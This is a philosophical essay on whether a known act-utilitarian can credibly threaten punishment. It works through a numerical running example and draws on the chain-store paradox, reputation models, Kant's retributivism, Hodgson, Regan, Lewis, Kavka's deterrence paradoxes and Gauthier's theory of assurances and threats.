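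Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, showed that backward induction can also rule out punishing early offenders to deter later ones. Most punishers expect to deal with other people later, so deterrence seems an obvious reason to be tough at first. In Selten's example, a chain store has branches in several towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market, each knowing what happened to the earlier ones. The store can fight an entrant, for example with a price war, but fighting costs more than sharing the market. Trockel (1986) calls the credibility of threats the crucial point in the debate about such games, and describes it as an abstract problem that one can study without the details of real markets.

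If the punisher is a utilitarian, the running example has the same structure as Kreps and Wilson's version of the game. We can see this by measuring the target's payoffs in units of 40 and the punisher's in units of 45, with the punisher's payoff set to zero when the offence goes unpunished.

| Course of events | Target | Utilitarian punisher |
|---|---|---|
| No offence | 0 | 2 |
| Offence, no punishment | 1/4 | 0 |
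| Offence, then punishment | −3/4 | −1 |

Now suppose the punisher faces twenty targets in turn. Punishing the first offender loses the punisher 1 unit, but deterring even one later offence gains 2. When the twentieth target offends, there is no later target to deter, so the punisher spares them, whatever happened before. The twentieth target will therefore offend regardless, and punishing the nineteenth would gain nothing. The nineteenth knows this and offends too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth and all the way back to the first, so everyone offends and the punisher never punishes. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that the logic would hold even if the punisher had somehow punished every offender so far, and the next target would still expect to go free.

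Selten called this a paradox because it conflicts with how sensible people would play. He concluded that explaining human behaviour seems to require a theory of limited rationality. In 1981 the economist Robert Rosenthal proposed that players should treat such games as ordinary decisions under uncertainty and assign their own probabilities to what the others will do later. On this view, a punisher who thinks targets will expect past behaviour to continue has good reason to punish early. Kreps and Wilson agreed that this approach can give the intuitive result, but objected that the probabilities are ad hoc.

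Their own solution keeps the players fully rational but makes the targets slightly unsure of the punisher's type, meaning the punisher's real payoffs. A weak punisher has the payoffs in the table and would rather not punish, while a strong punisher would rather punish, perhaps from enjoyment. Let $\delta$ be the probability that the targets initially assign to the punisher being strong.

The mechanism is easiest to see with two targets and a $\delta$ of 0.1. The second target is the last, so a weak punisher will spare them. They therefore refrain only if, by then, they think the chance that the punisher is strong is at least one in four. Now suppose the first target offends. If a weak punisher lets it pass, the second target learns the truth and offends too. If the punisher always punished regardless of type, the second target would learn nothing, still believe 0.1, and offend. So the weak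 punisher does best to punish sometimes, with a probability $m$ that makes a punishment just informative enough:

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9m}=\frac14, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac13.$$

After seeing a punishment, the second target expects the same payoff from offending as from refraining. In equilibrium they refrain half the time, so the weak punisher's expected gain (half of 2) equals the loss from punishing (1).

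For the first target, the chance of punishment is now $0.1+0.9\times\frac13=0.4$, which is above the one quarter needed to deter them. They therefore refrain, even though they think it 90 per cent likely that the punisher would rather not punish anyone. With only one target, a $\delta$ of 0.1 would not have been enough to deter that person.

Each additional target makes the threat easier to sustain. With these payoffs, a target with $n$ targets left to play (counting themselves) refrains if

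$$\delta > \left(\tfrac14\right)^n,$$

provided that no earlier target has offended. A doubt of one in a thousand is enough once five targets remain, because a quarter to the fifth power is 1/1024. Out of twenty targets, the first sixteen refrain. With six or more still to play, even a weak punisher would certainly punish an offence, because sparing one offender would reveal the truth to all the others.

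Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result with a different kind of doubt. Fighting is definitely costly for their established firm, but competitors think there is a tiny chance that it follows a simple rule of always fighting. If the firm does in fact always fight, and a one-in-four chance of a fight is enough to put off every competitor, then at most 4 competitors can ever enter when they initially put the chance of the rule at about one in a thousand. The limit is 9 for one in a million and 14 for one in a billion. These limits hold however many competitors there are. Milgrom and Roberts also find that a reputation is worth more, and justifies more spending, when its owner can use it more often.

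The person facing the threat need not be the one in doubt. In another of their examples, a firm faces two competitors, and the one who decides first is certain that the firm dislikes fighting. The firm can't tell whether the second competitor knows this too. Fighting the first competitor would cost the firm 0.2 and give it an even chance of keeping the second out, which is worth 1. The expected gain is 0.3, so the firm would fight, and the first competitor stays out even though it knows the firm dislikes fighting. Selten's kind of backward induction requires the punisher's reluctance to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

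These models explain why a punisher who cares only about the future might punish at a considerable loss, but they give that punisher no reason to punish the last offender. A weak punisher always spares the last offender, and the isolated target in the running example is the last target because it is the only one. Doubt about the punisher's type can still deter such a target if that doubt is above one quarter, but once the target has offended, the doubt gives a utilitarian no reason to follow through.

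The results also depend on what the targets are unsure about at the start. Kreps and Wilson suspected, but did not prove, that a careful choice of the initial doubt could produce almost any behaviour, and they noted that game theory cannot be used to determine which doubt is right. If the targets could see for certain that the punisher was weak, and all knew that the others could see it, Selten's result would hold again.

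### Punishment as something owed

Many people will think this argument misses the point of punishment. *Unit 5* of an Oklahoma State University textbook summarises the retributivist view that people who do wrong deserve to suffer, and that it is good when people get what they deserve. On this view, the offence itself is the reason to punish, and it remains a reason after the offence is over.

Immanuel Kant gave the most famous example in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797). The people of an island agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. Kant wrote that they must first execute the last murderer in their prison. Otherwise he will not have received what his deeds deserve, and the people will share in the bloodguilt for not having insisted on it. The execution cannot protect the society, because the society will no longer exist. Kant's answer would be the same even if the murderer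 were too frail to kill again elsewhere and the islanders never spread news of the execution. He held that a court must punish someone because he has committed a crime, and never merely as a means to some other good.

Some retributivists count deserved suffering as a good that adds to the total. In the running example, if giving the target what they deserve has a value of $v$, punishing produces $-135+v$, which is better than the −90 from not punishing if $v$ is greater than 45. A punisher who believes this can consider only the future and still follow through. Ignoring the target's pain wouldn't be enough, because the punisher's expense would still bring the total to −95, which is worse than −90. For Kant, the duty to punish doesn't depend on any such total.

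A utilitarian rejects $v$ because it is not part of anybody's welfare. The execution makes the murderer worse off and nobody better off, including the person he killed. The utilitarian can also explain why Kant's verdict appeals to people. In nearly every real society, letting murderers go would be dangerous, and the feelings people develop in those societies persist even when a philosopher stipulates that there is no danger.

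Retributivists can reply that the first argument assumes what it needs to prove, that only welfare matters. The explanation of our feelings is not decisive either, since one could presumably give a similar account of why people care about the suffering of strangers. Retributivists can also object that if the benefit of punishment comes entirely from how it looks, then punishing an innocent person whom everyone believes to be guilty should deter just as well. J. J. C. Smart, in *Utilitarianism and Punishment* (1991), cites H. J. McCloskey's argument that rule-utilitarianism, which judges rules rather than individual acts, is not much better off, because a practice of secretly punishing innocent people could conceivably have the best consequences. Utilitarians usually answer that such a practice would be very unlikely to stay secret, but this doesn't explain why it would be wrong if it did.

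This objection is strong, but it suggests only that we may not punish people who don't deserve it, which is a weaker claim than Kant's. Someone can accept that and still deny that we must punish people who do deserve it when no good will come of it. The island is a case where no good will come of it, so the retributivist has to rely on the judgment that the murderer's death is owed. The retributivist has given people who don't share that judgment no further reason to accept it.

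Some scholars read Kant as combining the two approaches, so that the state threatens punishment to deter crime but inflicts it according to desert. Pickering (2020), in *Against the Hybrid Interpretation of Kant's Theory of Punishment*, finds weak textual evidence for the deterrent half of this reading and none for the retributive half. Whether or not it was Kant's view, the combination would make threats more credible. A punisher who believes that offenders deserve their punishment still has a motive to punish after the offence, and so would count as strong in Kreps and Wilson's model even without enjoying punishment. But desert also limits how much such a punisher can threaten. If the offence in the running example deserves a punishment of only 8, a target who stands to gain 10 will commit it even when the punishment is certain.

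## Whether a known utilitarian can threaten punishment

Once an offence has been committed, an act-utilitarian has no remaining motive to punish it, unlike a punisher who believes in desert. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), the Australian lawyer and philosopher D. H. Hodgson argued that people whom everyone knows to be act-utilitarians would lose all the benefits of punishment, promising and truth-telling, even if they never made a mistake in applying their theory.

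### Hodgson's argument about punishment

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, reconstructs the argument with a dictator called Rex. Everyone is rational and knows that Rex is an act-utilitarian, and the only possible benefit of punishment is deterring later offences. If there is a known last occasion for offending, the argument works by backward induction, as in Selten's chain-store paradox, and Rex never punishes anyone.

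An endless series has no last occasion to reason back from, so Hodgson needed a different argument for it. Suppose act-utilitarianism requires Rex to punish every offender. Everybody knows what his theory requires, so they already expect him to punish the second offender and all the later ones. Punishing the first therefore can't create that expectation. It would do harm and no good, so his theory forbids it, which contradicts the supposition.

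Regan replies that this assumes people would still expect Rex to punish the second offender after watching him let the first one go. If their expectations were that rigid, punishing would be pointless and act-utilitarianism would be right to forbid it. But people can know something about a person and still change their minds about it later. If letting the first offender off would make people doubt that Rex would punish later offenders, he has an ordinary utilitarian reason to punish the first.

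We can see how this might work with the numbers of the running example. Suppose that after each target there is a chance $c$ that another will come along. Everyone expects the punisher to punish for as long as they have never spared an offender, and never to punish again once they have. Punishing today's offender loses 45. Sparing them leads every later target to offend, at a loss of 90 each, and the expected number of later targets is $c/(1-c)$. Punishing is better if

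$$90\times\frac{c}{1-c} > 45,$$

which is true whenever $c$ is above one third. The targets' expectation is then correct, even though they know that the punisher is an act-utilitarian. But suppose they expect the punisher never to punish, whatever has happened before. Then punishing achieves nothing, the punisher doesn't do it, and this expectation is correct as well. Regan thinks that act-utilitarianism is almost certainly indeterminate in this way. It permits a working practice of punishment but doesn't guarantee one. He doesn't claim to have proved that act-utilitarians can influence what people expect of them. He only asks why they shouldn't be able to, since everybody else can.

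Regan works out his reply only for the endless series, which he considers more realistic because actual offenders can't identify a last occasion. The reply doesn't help in the isolated case, where $c$ is zero, because the punisher has no later expectations to protect. A target who knows that the punisher is an act-utilitarian therefore has no reason to fear punishment.

### Lewis's reply about truthfulness

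Hodgson argues that expectations about truth-telling are circular when the speaker is a known act-utilitarian, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics Handout 15* sets out his argument step by step. An act-utilitarian will reliably tell the truth only if doing so has the best consequences, which depends on whether the listener expects the truth. The listener knows this, and so expects the truth only if they think the speaker thinks they expect it. Neither of them therefore has an independent reason to tell the truth or to expect it.

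The philosopher David Lewis replied in 1972 with an example. Two act-utilitarians sit in separate rooms, each with a red and a green button. The result is good if they press the same colour and bad if they don't. One sends the other a message saying she has pressed red. If Hodgson were right, the message would give the other no reason to press red, which is very hard to believe. Lewis thought Hodgson had tacitly assumed that his utilitarians could reason only from his own description of them. But nothing in act-utilitarianism rules out their also knowing that they generally tell each other the truth when it is useful to do so.

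Piper, in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, objects that this begs the question, because Hodgson's challenge was to explain how such people could establish a habit of truthfulness. Piper seems right that Lewis doesn't explain how the habit begins. But if people already have the habit, perhaps because they acquired it before they became utilitarians, Hodgson's argument gives them no reason to drop it.

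Lewis's reply about truth-telling doesn't carry over to threats. Once the listener expects the truth, telling it is the best thing the speaker can do, so the expectation sustains itself. Promises are similar. On the simplest act-consequentialist account, as Liberman (2020) describes it, the duty to keep a promise comes from the expectations that making it has raised, and lasts only as long as fulfilling them does more good than disappointing them. A threat also raises an expectation, but an offender who escapes the expected punishment is relieved, so the expectation gives a utilitarian no reason to carry out the threat. Regan calls coordination among act-utilitarians the easiest of Hodgson's problems because they all want the same outcome, but a threat of punishment has to influence criminals, who don't share that aim.

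In another reply to Hodgson, Peter Singer suggested that an act-utilitarian's promise could work as a forecast. The speaker in effect says that they will do something as long as it isn't worse than not doing it, and that they now believe it won't be. The MIT handout questions whether such a forecast would be as useful as an ordinary promise, but it would have some use. A threat in the same form would be useless in the running example, because the punisher would be saying that they will punish if punishing turns out to be for the best, and the target knows that it won't.

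### Bluffing

The obvious solution is for the utilitarian to lie, since utilitarians have no general objection to deceiving people for their own good. Bentham's remark about hanging a man in effigy seems to recommend such deception. *The Rationale of Punishment* calls any real punishment beyond what is needed to produce the appearance of it "misery run to waste".

In the isolated case a bluff is better than a sincere threat if both are equally convincing. When a bluff fails, the total is −90, because the punisher lets the offender go. When a sincere threat fails, the total is −135. If a share $q_b$ of targets offend in spite of a bluff and a share $q_s$ in spite of a sincere threat, sincerity is better only if

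$$135\,q_s < 90\,q_b,$$

that is, if it reduces the number of failures by more than a third. When 30 per cent of targets see through bluffs, a sincere threat has to keep its failures below 20 per cent to be worth making.

So a lot depends on whether the target can tell a bluff from a sincere threat. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) mentions three situations in which they probably can. The punisher may be a bad liar, or may be a group that has to decide collectively, or the target may be shrewd and know the punisher well. A government that bluffs about nuclear retaliation has to worry about leaks and spies. But a target who knows that the punisher is an act-utilitarian doesn't need a spy, because the inequality above is enough to show that the punisher would prefer to bluff. Henry Sidgwick made a similar point about lying, in a passage that Piper quotes in *Utility, Publicity,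 and Manipulation*. He wrote that enlightened utilitarians couldn't justify telling a lie while admitting that it would be inexpedient for others in the same position to tell it, because they would have no grounds for expecting those others to behave differently.

A partly sham system of punishment can still deter after people discover the sham, provided they can't tell which punishments are fake. Suppose a state catches every offender but only pretends to punish 70 per cent of them, and everyone learns this figure. A target still faces a 0.3 chance of real punishment and holds back, since $10-40\times0.3=-2$. Regan makes much the same point about Rex, who can let people know that he sometimes spares offenders provided that he doesn't say in advance which ones. An open lottery among offenders would deter just as well without any deception. But the remaining 30 per cent of the punishments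 must be real. If people learn that all of them are fake, $p$ drops to zero, and to deter anyone after that the punisher has to start really punishing, perhaps more often than before, to overcome the suspicion.

John Rawls devised a test for practices that depend on deceit in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). He was answering E. F. Carritt's version of the objection that utilitarianism would justify punishing an innocent person whom everyone believes guilty. Rawls asked who would have the authority to do this, and invented an institution called "telishment" as an answer. During a wave of crimes, senior judges may have an innocent person convicted if, after consulting the police, the government and some legislators, they think it best for society. Rawls thought describing the institution was enough to show how dangerous it would be. Nobody could check whether the officials were staying within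 their powers, and people would not know whether a convicted man had done anything, whether to pity him, or whether they would be next. He argued that punishment works rather like a system of prices, and that telishment would be like a shop where the prices change at random and customers learn them only after agreeing to buy.

An institution of fake hangings would face some of these hazards. Its officials would need a licence to deceive everyone else, and people would start to wonder whether the burglar had really gone to prison. But the doubt would make them less afraid rather than more, and no innocent person would suffer. Rawls's argument is also a prediction about how large institutions work, and he concludes only that a utilitarian case for telishment is most unlikely. It has little force against one punisher who makes one empty threat to one stranger. The punisher in the running example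 can't bluff because the target knows what sort of person is making the threat.

### Does the rule require a useless punishment?

A rule-utilitarian punisher may avoid this problem, because they consider the punishment right if the best rule requires it. But it is unclear why the best rule wouldn't make an exception for punishments that do only harm. Such an exception would cover the only punishment in the running example.

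The answer depends on whether the target knows about the exception. If they do, they offend, and the total is −90. The rule without the exception does better on average as long as fewer than two thirds of targets offend anyway. In that case, a rule-utilitarian who chooses among public rules should reject the exception, even though the rule requires a punishment that helps nobody when the threat fails. A secret exception would be better still, since each failure would bring the total to −90 instead of −135. To reject a secret exception, the rule-utilitarian has to insist that a moral rule must be public, or argue, as Rawls does, that secret powers would end badly.

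It also matters what "the best rule" means. Many rule-utilitarians judge a rule by what would happen if people generally accepted it, which leaves room for some people to break it. Regan examines a version that asks what would happen if everyone always complied, and shows that it can fail to determine what people should do when somebody doesn't. In his example, two people called Whiff and Poof each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both press, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. One set of rules requires both to press whatever the other does. Another set is the same except that it requires Whiff not to press if Poof doesn't. With full compliance they both press under either set, so the two sets are equally good by this test, although they require opposite things of Whiff if Poof fails to press. Similarly, if everyone complied with a rule against offending, nobody would need punishing,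 so the test can't distinguish a code that punishes offenders from one that forgives them.

Suppose a public rule, chosen for the effects of its general acceptance, requires punishment. The punisher may still wonder why they should follow it when punishing does no good. Rawls answers that a practice can be justified by its usefulness and still not allow the people in it to appeal to usefulness case by case. Someone who breaks a promise and explains only that this was best on the whole hasn't understood what promising is. Similarly, a chess player can't defend an illegal move by arguing that the game would be better if the rules allowed it.

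This is convincing for a judge, who holds an office somebody else created and cannot change the penalties. It is less convincing for a lone punisher who adopted the rule themselves and can drop it as soon as the target has offended. Rawls also thinks that utilitarians would want every practice to allow the excuse that following it would have had extremely severe consequences. A punisher who accepts this can carry out a threat to fine someone but not a threat to destroy a city, so a target who knows about the excuse will disregard the most terrible threats.

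Kavka turns this into a dilemma. If the rule-utilitarian's code requires people to do the most useful act whenever an enormous amount is at stake, then it forbids the most destructive retaliations, and the difficulty about threatening them returns. If the code doesn't require this, it seems to give consequences less weight than any reasonable moral theory should, let alone a utilitarian one.

### Kavka's paradoxes

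Kavka wanted to know what a good person should do when only a sincere threat will work. His example is a nation whose one reliable protection against a nuclear attack is the threat to retaliate. Its rival would probably discover a bluff. But if the attack came, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. He calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. An agent is in one if they believe, reasonably and correctly, that

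1. they probably have to intend to harm innocent people if an extremely harmful and unjust offence takes place, because otherwise they can't prevent it,
2. this intention would very likely deter the offence,
3. the offence and the threatened harm are both very large, and the threatened harm is of roughly the same size or smaller, and
4. they would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat if the offence took place.

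Kavka thought few real situations meet the first condition, because bluffing is usually a promising option. The running example has the same structure on a small scale if the target can see through bluffs. Kavka's situations include innocent victims and enormous stakes in order to trouble people who aren't utilitarians. A loss of 45 with no compensating benefit is already a conclusive reason for an act-utilitarian not to punish.

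He relies on one moral assumption, that people should do the most useful act when a very great deal is at stake. He limits it to cases where the aim is to prevent a disaster involving serious injustice and the act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Even someone who thinks killing the innocent is always wrong might accept this. He derives three conclusions from the assumption, each contradicting something most people believe.

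**It can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do.** Retaliating would be wrong, by the fourth condition. But intending to retaliate is, by the first three, probably necessary to prevent a catastrophe and very likely to succeed, so the assumption makes it right to form that intention. This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious because a man whose murder plot fails only because his victim has a heart attack is as bad as a murderer. But such a plot ordinarily matters because of the murder it leads to, whereas a deterrent intention has its own effects on what other people do, and if it succeeds, the intended act never takes place. The person who forms it may have no wish to retaliate. Finkelstein (2022), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, likewise allows that a military commander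 may threaten an enemy with disproportionate retaliation that would ordinarily be impermissible.

**A rational and good agent can't form the intention.** Such an agent knows that the moral reasons against retaliating are conclusive. Someone who doesn't treat them as conclusive reasons for themselves isn't good, and someone who does but is still disposed to retaliate isn't rational. A rational and good agent could vow to retaliate, but in Kavka's view that would only be trying to intend it, because a rational intention has to rest on reasons for doing the thing intended. (He later isolated this difficulty in his toxin puzzle.) A vengeful person can form the intention, so there are right acts that bad people can perform and good people can't. This contradicts the principle that an act is right if and only if a good person would do it. Kavka points out that this is close to Hodgson's paradox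 about utilitarianism and deterrence.

**Such an agent may have to corrupt themselves.** If preventing the disaster requires intending to punish, and only a worse person can intend it, then a good person ought to try to become worse. This contradicts the principle that it is wrong to make oneself less virtuous deliberately. One can hand the decision to somebody known to be vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically, and Kavka suggests treating one's own future self as another such agent. The method would be something like re-education. He compares it to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits.

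One objection to the last argument is that decent people would probably fail to corrupt themselves and should bluff instead. Kavka answers that they can try to corrupt themselves and bluff if that fails. If the disaster is bad enough, even a small chance of success is worth having. He adds that a nation already willing to retaliate faces the same puzzle in reverse, since it would be wrong for it to reform. Thomas Nagel had objected to the idea of a justified sacrifice of moral integrity, because doing what is justified preserves one's integrity. Kavka replies that a person can do nothing wrong in starting a process and still become a worse person because of it.

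Kavka thinks that act-utilitarians can accept all three conclusions. They have to give up the three principles, but they regard correcting our moral beliefs as part of their job. A follower of what he calls Extreme Kantianism, for whom only a person's character and will matter morally, can reject all three conclusions. Kavka finds both positions too one-sided. He is willing to restrict the principle about wrongful intentions, but he can't comfortably accept that virtue may prevent right action or that morality may require self-corruption. He admits that he sees no satisfactory way out.

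Accepting the conclusions doesn't enable a known act-utilitarian to make a credible threat, however. A punisher who has learned to value revenge can make one if the target notices the change, but that punisher is no longer an act-utilitarian. According to the MIT handout, Hodgson said the same about habits of keeping promises. Act-utilitarianism may recommend forming them, but people can do so only by resolving not to apply it to the acts in question. The change is also worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh its side effects. If a fifth of targets would offend anyway, the average total is −27 instead of −90, so the new character must do less than 63 units of damage elsewhere.

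### Lewis on nuclear deterrence

Lewis returned to the subject in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). He agreed with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil, and didn't think this needed much explaining. Forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. He was arguing against David Gauthier, who held that if it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to carry it out.

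The paradox has two versions, one about what is rational and one about what is right. Lee (1985), in *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence*, treats them as instances of one pattern. It seems rational to threaten nuclear retaliation but irrational to carry it out. Yet threatening to do something irrational also seems irrational, since the opponent will see that there is no reason to follow through. Lewis thought the two versions coincide when someone's ends are good and urgent enough.

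The person who forms the intention is harder to judge. If American nuclear deterrence were a case of this kind, the officers in the missile fields would be great benefactors who had protected their country in the best way possible. They would also be ready to massacre millions of people, most of whom had no say in the attack, purely for revenge. Lewis accepted both descriptions. He saw no need for a single verdict on the whole person and suggested leaving that to anyone who believes in a Last Judgment.

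But Lewis denied that American deterrence was such a case. He compared the paradox to a puzzle for Christians in which the Devil offers to save seven souls in exchange for yours. If you accept, you seem to be both a supreme hero and a damned soul. Lewis thought that a Christian should reject the story, because the Devil has no power to buy or sell salvation. He found it just as preposterous that a president could know, after a nuclear attack, that nothing was left except vengeance. The president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them had been, but not how much of the country would survive. Surrender might be best, or destroying the enemy's unfired missiles, or a limited reply that stopped the war. A counterattack might therefore be right, and the retaliators needed only to intend to launch one if it was. Lewis thought that this provided plenty of deterrence,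 because even an attack aimed only at missiles would destroy much more than missiles, and the enemy couldn't be sure that angry people would stop there.

Kavka and the philosopher Anthony Kenny suggested that the paradox must still arise in the worst case, an all-out attack answered by another. Lewis replied that a country under all-out attack couldn't tell that the attack was all-out. If its officers did intend useless revenge, they would be wicked and ought to lose their posts, but there would be no paradox, because the intention wasn't needed for deterrence and was wrong to form.

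This last claim depends on how easy it is to deter an enemy. Lewis's main evidence was that a much smaller arsenal had seemed enough to deter Stalin, which is suggestive, though Stalin may have had other reasons not to attack. The rest of the argument applies to any punisher who is unsure what punishing would achieve. In the running example, a target who sees more than a one-in-four chance that the punisher will find punishment useful has reason to hold back, even if the punisher is a known act-utilitarian who would never punish out of spite. In the isolated case, however, the punisher and the target both know that punishing will do no good, so the intention to punish only if it is right is an intention to let the target go.

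## Whether a useful disposition to punish makes punishing rational

A utilitarian who faces one perceptive target would do well to intend to punish, but would have no reason to punish if the target offended. In 1983 Kavka published a puzzle that raises the same difficulty without any victims. In Gauthier's version (*Assure and Threaten*, 1994), a wealthy scholar will pay a volunteer a million dollars at midnight if he then believes that the volunteer sincerely intends to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin causes a day of misery but no lasting harm. The scholar reads intentions so well that pretending won't work. The volunteer doesn't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and by eight o'clock the money has either arrived or not.

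Kavka thought that a rational volunteer couldn't earn the money. The volunteer knows at midnight that drinking will bring nothing but a day's illness, and a rational person can't intend to do something they know they will have no reason to do. David Gauthier thought that a rational volunteer would form the intention, collect the million and then drink the toxin.

Gauthier imagines a volunteer who can arrange to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube that will release the toxin at eight. If this convinced the scholar and nothing easier would, it would surely be worth doing for a million dollars. Simply deciding to drink earns the same money without the bad night, so Gauthier concludes that it must be rational too. But a volunteer who has merely decided to drink still has to choose to drink in the morning, which the volunteer on the couch never has to do. Gauthier's opponents can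 agree that deciding to drink would be best, if one could do it, and deny only that drinking is rational.

On the standard account, a person's reasons for an act depend only on what the act will bring about. Someone who always reasons this way loses the million dollars. Gauthier argues more generally that a theory of rationality shouldn't hinder people's aims in this way, so he judges a way of deliberating by everything it leads to, including the opportunities that come only to people who deliberate that way.

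### From a useful intention to a rational act

Gauthier had used a similar argument to defend nuclear retaliation in a 1984 paper. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. Forming the intention to retaliate has the best expected results, so it is rational to form it.
2. It is never rational to intend to do something irrational.
3. So if the enemy attacks anyway, it must be rational to retaliate.

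In the running example, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the target offends despite the punisher's intention. Forming the intention is clearly rational, because it improves the average total from −90 to −13.5. If the target offends anyway, the punisher should punish, under Gauthier's 1984 theory. The further loss of 45 is no objection, because the punisher already allowed for it when forming the intention.

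Gauthier's critics dispute the conclusion in different ways. Kavka accepted the second premise but denied that a rational agent can form the intention. Lewis, in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, approved of the intention but condemned acting on it.

Gauthier replied to Lewis that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answers that the policy requires only the intention to retaliate, and if the intention works, no retaliation takes place. He considers retaliation an unwelcome side effect of having the intention, and argues that one can accept a policy without endorsing its side effects.

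Gauthier also appealed to the agent's integrity over time. The person who retaliates is internally unchanged from when they rationally formed the intention, so it seems strange to call them irrational now. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, doubts that this helps. Such a person rejects vicious and useless acts in other contexts, so it is hard to see how they keep their integrity when they form the intention. Kroon still thinks that a rational agent can form the intention, but that retaliating would be irrational.

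The philosopher Mark Vorobej made a more damaging objection, because he was willing to judge acts by the dispositions behind them, meaning settled tendencies to choose in a certain way. The best disposition to have is a retaliatory one before the attack, but a non-retaliatory one after it. Someone who always acts on the best available disposition therefore won't retaliate, and an enemy can predict this.

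Gauthier had anticipated the objection and thought it double-counted the loss from retaliating. MacIntosh sides with Vorobej because the situation has changed. When forming the intention to punish, the punisher in the example accepts a one-in-ten risk of losing another 45 in return for a nine-in-ten chance of saving 90. After the offence, the 90 can no longer be saved, and punishing would certainly lose a further 45.

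### Assurances and threats

By 1994 Gauthier had abandoned this defence of retaliation. He still thought that a commitment can make it rational to do something disadvantageous, but only if keeping the commitment leaves the agent better off than if they had never made it. He uses two stories about farmers to explain the difference between commitments that meet this condition and those that don't.

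Gauthier discusses a farmer whose crops will be ready next week and whose neighbour's will be ready a week later. Both will do better if they harvest together. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about the neighbour, so returning the neighbour's help would take work and bring the farmer no benefit. The neighbour knows this and will help only if the farmer sincerely assures him of help in return. If the farmer does so and the neighbour helps, the farmer will be better off even after keeping the assurance than if each had harvested alone. Gauthier thinks this makes it rational to keep it. The farmer would do better still by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, but nobody can plan to do that, because an assurance that one plans to break isn't sincere.

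In the other story, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane to the public road. One proposes to stop contributing, expecting the other to maintain the lane alone. The second farmer threatens to let it decay. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves the second farmer without a decent lane, which is worse for them than doing all the work. Without the threat, they would have had to do all the work, so the failed threat has gained nothing that could justify letting the lane decay. The farmer in Florida can at least point to a harvest that went better than it otherwise would have.

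Under the 1994 test, the punisher in the running example should spare the offender, because punishing produces a total of −135, and without the threat the total would have been −90. A rational punisher can foresee this, so they can't sincerely make the threat. Drinking the toxin passes the test, because the volunteer who drinks it is still far better off than if they had never formed the intention.

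Gauthier changed his mind because of what an agent learns when a threat fails. A threat can be worth making even if it will probably fail. If six targets in ten would offend anyway, the average total is −81 with the threat and −90 without it. But once the threat has failed, even if the punisher expected it to, the punisher knows that this particular threat did no good, and Gauthier argues that carrying it out would disregard that knowledge. A farmer whose neighbour has turned up to help, by contrast, has not learned that his own commitment did no good.

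The same test also rules out some useful assurances. In another of Gauthier's examples, two people get 9 and 5 if they don't help each other. If they do, the first gets 10, and the second has a 0.8 chance of 8 and a 0.2 chance of nothing, an average of 6.4. Both would therefore gain, on average, if the second person gave an assurance of help and kept it whatever happened. But if the second person is unlucky, keeping the assurance leaves them worse off than if they had never given it, so on Gauthier's test they won't keep it. The first person then expects only $0.8\times10=8$ from helping, which is less than 9, and refuses.

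MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, objects that the 1994 theory saves people from an unlikely disaster by exposing them to a certain one. In the running example, a punisher who can't threaten gets −90 every time, while one who makes a threat with a one-in-ten chance of failing gets −13.5 on average. Gauthier wants to judge ways of deliberating by how well their users can expect to do, and by that standard his old theory seems better than his new one. He concedes that the new theory sometimes stops people from doing as well as they could. But he thinks that no theory can make an agent's choices look best from every point in time, and that the old one requires people to act in ways they can foresee will be disastrous for them.

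Gauthier's farmers are self-interested, but his reasoning doesn't depend on that. He takes his aim to be that his own life go well, and allows that someone might instead want the world to go well from their own perspective. He doesn't consider people who all want the world to go as well as possible, because once fully informed they would have nothing to disagree about. In the running example only the punisher has this aim, so the conflict with the target remains. But the theory helps a utilitarian less than it helps a self-interested person. A utilitarian farmer would normally return the neighbour's help anyway, because the neighbour gains more than the farmer loses. A utilitarian does have trouble making threats, but Gauthier's new theory doesn't license a threat to a single target.

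### Policies of retaliation

Gauthier does allow some retaliation as part of a general policy. A firm might adopt a policy of punishing competitors who cut their prices. On a particular occasion, punishing them may lose money, even allowing for the effect on the firm's reputation. But the firm should compare its position with what it would have expected if it had never adopted the policy, and the policy may have prevented many other price cuts. If so, Gauthier thinks the firm should retaliate.

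Suppose the punisher in the running example has a policy towards twenty targets. Each can tell that the punisher is sincere, but none will ever learn what happened to the others. Nineteen refrain and the last one offends. If the punisher punishes the offender, the total for all twenty is −135. Without the policy, it would have been twenty times −90, or −1,800. On Gauthier's theory, it is therefore rational to punish, although nobody is left to deter. The policy passes his test as long as fewer than two thirds of the targets offend. The rule-utilitarian's public rule has the same threshold, but Gauthier applies it to the share of targets who have offended or can still be expected to. A policy that only ever covers one target fails if that target offends.

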